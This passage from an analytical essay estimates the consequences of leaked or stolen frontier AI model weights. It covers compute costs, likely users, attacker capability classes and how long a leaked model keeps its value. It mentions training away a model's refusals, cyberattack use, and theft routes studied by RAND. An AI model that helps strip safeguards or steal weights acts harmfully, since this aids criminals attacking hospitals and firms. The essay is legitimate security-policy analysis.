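A large workstation that holds the model in ordinary memory and reads it at 400 gigabytes per second could produce at most about eight tokens per second. A desktop that reads the weights from a fast drive at 10 gigabytes per second would need about five seconds per token. A long programming or hacking job may require a million tokens, which would take about a day and a half on the workstation and two months on the desktop.

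Fewer people would probably use a leaked model than use Kimi. Anyone without the hardware can pay a company to run Kimi, but a reputable company wouldn't offer a stolen model. People without the hardware would have to rent chips or buy access from a less scrupulous seller. The market for such access could grow quickly, since one server can handle many customers' requests at once.

### First users and later users

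Hobbyists and independent researchers would probably be the first to show the leaked model working, as they were with LLaMA. They now have plenty of software for running very large models. The most likely cause of delay is an unusual architecture. If the leak contained only weights, somebody would have to reconstruct that architecture and write new code for it, which could take more than a week.

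Criminals would soon follow. A leaked model would take more preparation to use than the LockBit builder, which needed almost none, but it wouldn't need the months of adaptation that Babuk's source code did. Renting the hardware for $18 or $37 an hour would also cost little compared with a ransom. Some criminals would use stolen cloud keys to avoid paying even that. Thieves who found planted keys used them within minutes to mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense, and they could use the same kind of key to rent AI processors.

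Proof of criminal use would appear later than the use itself, because a victim sees only what the model produced. To get proof, investigators would need to seize a server, infiltrate a group that sells access or catch a criminal boasting. That is why the 60% forecast is lower than the others. If six months passed without a report of such proof, someone might still have misused the model.

Later users would mostly work with altered versions. Volunteers would compress the weights and train away the model's refusals, as they have done with thousands of open models. Merging would be less common than it was with NovelAI's model, because there may be no related public models to merge a closed company's model with. Distillation could matter more, because it could pass part of the leaked model's ability to models small enough to run on a laptop. Those models would still have that ability even if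 the owner removed every copy of the original.

Established companies would mostly stay away for the reasons they avoided leaked source code.

### How long the leaked model would stay valuable

A leaked model loses most of its special appeal once people can legally download one that is just as good. The time until then is roughly

W = g − a

where g is the number of months by which open-weight models trail closed ones, and a is the model's age in months, counted from its public release, when it leaks. If the model leaks before release, a is negative. When g is 4, a model that leaks a month after release keeps its lead for three months, while one that leaks six months before release keeps it for ten.

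Recent measurements of g vary with the test:

| Measurement | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the day Moonshot released its weights | 64 days |
| Amazon's Ergo, on the day of its release | 175 days |
| Average on Epoch AI's general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's tests of cyberattack skills, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's index of cyberattack skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
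| Private benchmarks, whose questions aren't public | 8 to 10 months |

The first two figures come from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which finds the first public closed model to reach each open model's score. Epoch AI, a research group, measured the four-month average. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the gap in cyberattack skills had narrowed from 6 to 10 months. The later estimate comes from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Ergo has a trillion parameters, so a free model of the size in the hardware example already exists.

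*How far behind are open models?* found a gap of only 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks. Private benchmarks are a useful check on that figure because developers may have trained their models on public questions or similar ones, which would make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. For the same reason, the nine-month forecast is more likely to hold for public benchmarks than for real work.

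Raschka also points out that companies may reach a score with a private model long before they release a model that matches it. An unreleased model is the most valuable target for a thief, and the public has no direct measurement of how far ahead such models are.

The lag could also grow. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes American companies' concern that foreign competitors train cheaper models on the outputs of theirs. If the companies stop this, some open-weight models may fall further behind, and leaked weights would stay valuable for longer.

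**Falling prices.** Even before a free model catches up, the leaked one faces cheaper competition. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. If P is the cost at first, the cost after t years is

P × 13^(−t)

After three months it is 53% of P, after six months 28%, and after a year 8%. The decline is steepest for a newly reached level of performance, at 66% in the first quarter, and slows to 32% per quarter two years later.

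A thief's costs don't fall on this schedule. The median rental price of the newest group of processors in Sarı's index rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though this may be partly because the mix of chips on offer changed. Better software would make a leaked model somewhat cheaper to run, but its size is fixed. Competitors can replace a large model with a smaller one that scores just as well.

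The 13-fold figure is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to a thousandfold for token prices at some performance levels. One reader of the Epoch AI article objected that investors are subsidising AI companies, so prices may have fallen faster than costs. Another expected the cost of a finished, checked piece of work to fall much more slowly than the cost of a test answer. If either reader is right, a leaked model would keep its value longer than the formula implies.

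Price hardly matters to some users. A criminal who wants a model that never refuses and keeps no records can't get one from a cheaper commercial service, so the leaked model stays attractive until an open-weight model matches it. Open-weight models seem to take a few months longer to catch up on cyberattacks than on general benchmarks.

### How much harm would a leak add?

The cost of the hardware would deter most casual misusers. Someone who wants to write scam emails has no reason to rent eight H200s when a free model on a laptop can write them.

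Free models can also already carry out some fairly serious attacks. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. Such a fix shows an attacker where the flaw is. GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 apiece, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. An attacker who can do this with a free model gains less from stealing a better one.

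But the same $1,000 would rent eight H200s for 27 hours. Anyone who can afford to attack Firefox with GLM-5.3 can also afford to rent hardware for a leaked trillion-parameter model, and quantisation would roughly halve the cost. Price therefore limits how many people could misuse a leaked model much more than it limits what a capable gang could do with it.

The capability lead isn't always small either. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2, the previous version, to be significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models. In April 2026, according to AISI, two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. A leak just after such a jump would give criminals abilities that no free model had.

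A leak on the day of release would also take away the defenders' head start. While only closed models have a new ability, a company can offer it first to people who find and fix flaws, and it can cut off customers who use it to attack. Open-weight models catch up some months later, and by then defenders have fixed some of the flaws.

People disagree about who would win that race. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, who opposes releasing dangerous capabilities, thinks Delangue's argument is overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week, which a hospital can't do.

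Events in the autumn of 2026 gave some support to both of them. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) writes that AI's cyber risks began to materialise that October, with a rush of critical software flaws that some people called "Black October". But Lambert also sees the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working.

Papadatos seems closer to right about the first weeks after a leak, when hospitals and small firms would still be installing updates, and Delangue seems closer about the longer run. The share of attacks that would have happened without the leak would start low and rise as free models caught up. A leaked year-old model would probably add very little harm, but a leaked unreleased model with a new ability to attack computers could add a great deal in a few months, even if only a few hundred groups could run it.

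### Private theft

What happens after a private theft depends on who the thief is. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money they can put into one operation:

| Class | Type of operation | Rough limit on resources |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | amateur attempts | one skilled person, several days, $1,000 |
| OC2 | professional opportunists | one skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
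| OC3 | criminal syndicates and insiders | ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| OC4 | standard operations by leading state agencies and similar bodies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| OC5 | top-priority operations by the most capable of those bodies | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The study lists 38 ways to steal weights and estimates how feasible each would be for each class of attacker, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* from Irregular, a security company whose chief executive helped write the study. It sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the matching class of attacker.

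RAND drew up these classes in 2024, when an operation's capacity depended mostly on how many skilled people it could employ. AI agents now do some of the work those people did. Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours, though they didn't reach the weights. A small group with good agents may now manage what used to take a larger one, so a company that chose its defences for OC3 may have to assume that more attackers have reached that level.

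Criminals in OC3 would probably try to extort the company first. If it refused to pay, there would be about a 60% chance of the weights becoming public within a year. Electronic Arts' files came out within two months of the first known offer, and part of CD Projekt Red's within about four months, though Grand Theft Auto V's code took 15 months. The forecast is no higher than that because a gang could also make money by running the model and selling access to it. It could do this without handing over the file, which avoids the problem that made stolen game engines so hard to sell. The forecast would be wrong if gangs repeatedly proved they had weights, went unpaid and still hadn't published them after a year.

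A state agency in OC4 or OC5 would have little reason to publish stolen weights. It could run the model at full precision in its own data centres, train it further for spying or military work, and study it for clues to the methods the company used to build it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways to steal such methods directly, so an agency that could get the weights would probably try to steal the methods too.

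If a state stole a model's weights, the public would probably not learn of it for at least a year (75%). An agency can use stolen weights without touching the owner's servers, which is where Storm-0558 was detected. This forecast is the hardest to check because undiscovered thefts can't be counted. It would be wrong if later indictments, defectors or declassified files showed that most such thefts had become public within a year.

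Stolen weights would lose their value nearly as quickly for a state as for anyone else, because the same free models would catch up. A few months' lead may still be very valuable to an intelligence agency that wants to break into particular networks before their owners fix the vulnerabilities. A rival developer has less need to steal, since distillation can copy part of a model's ability through ordinary access. But distillation takes time and captures only what appears in the model's answers, while the weights provide all of the model's abilities at once.
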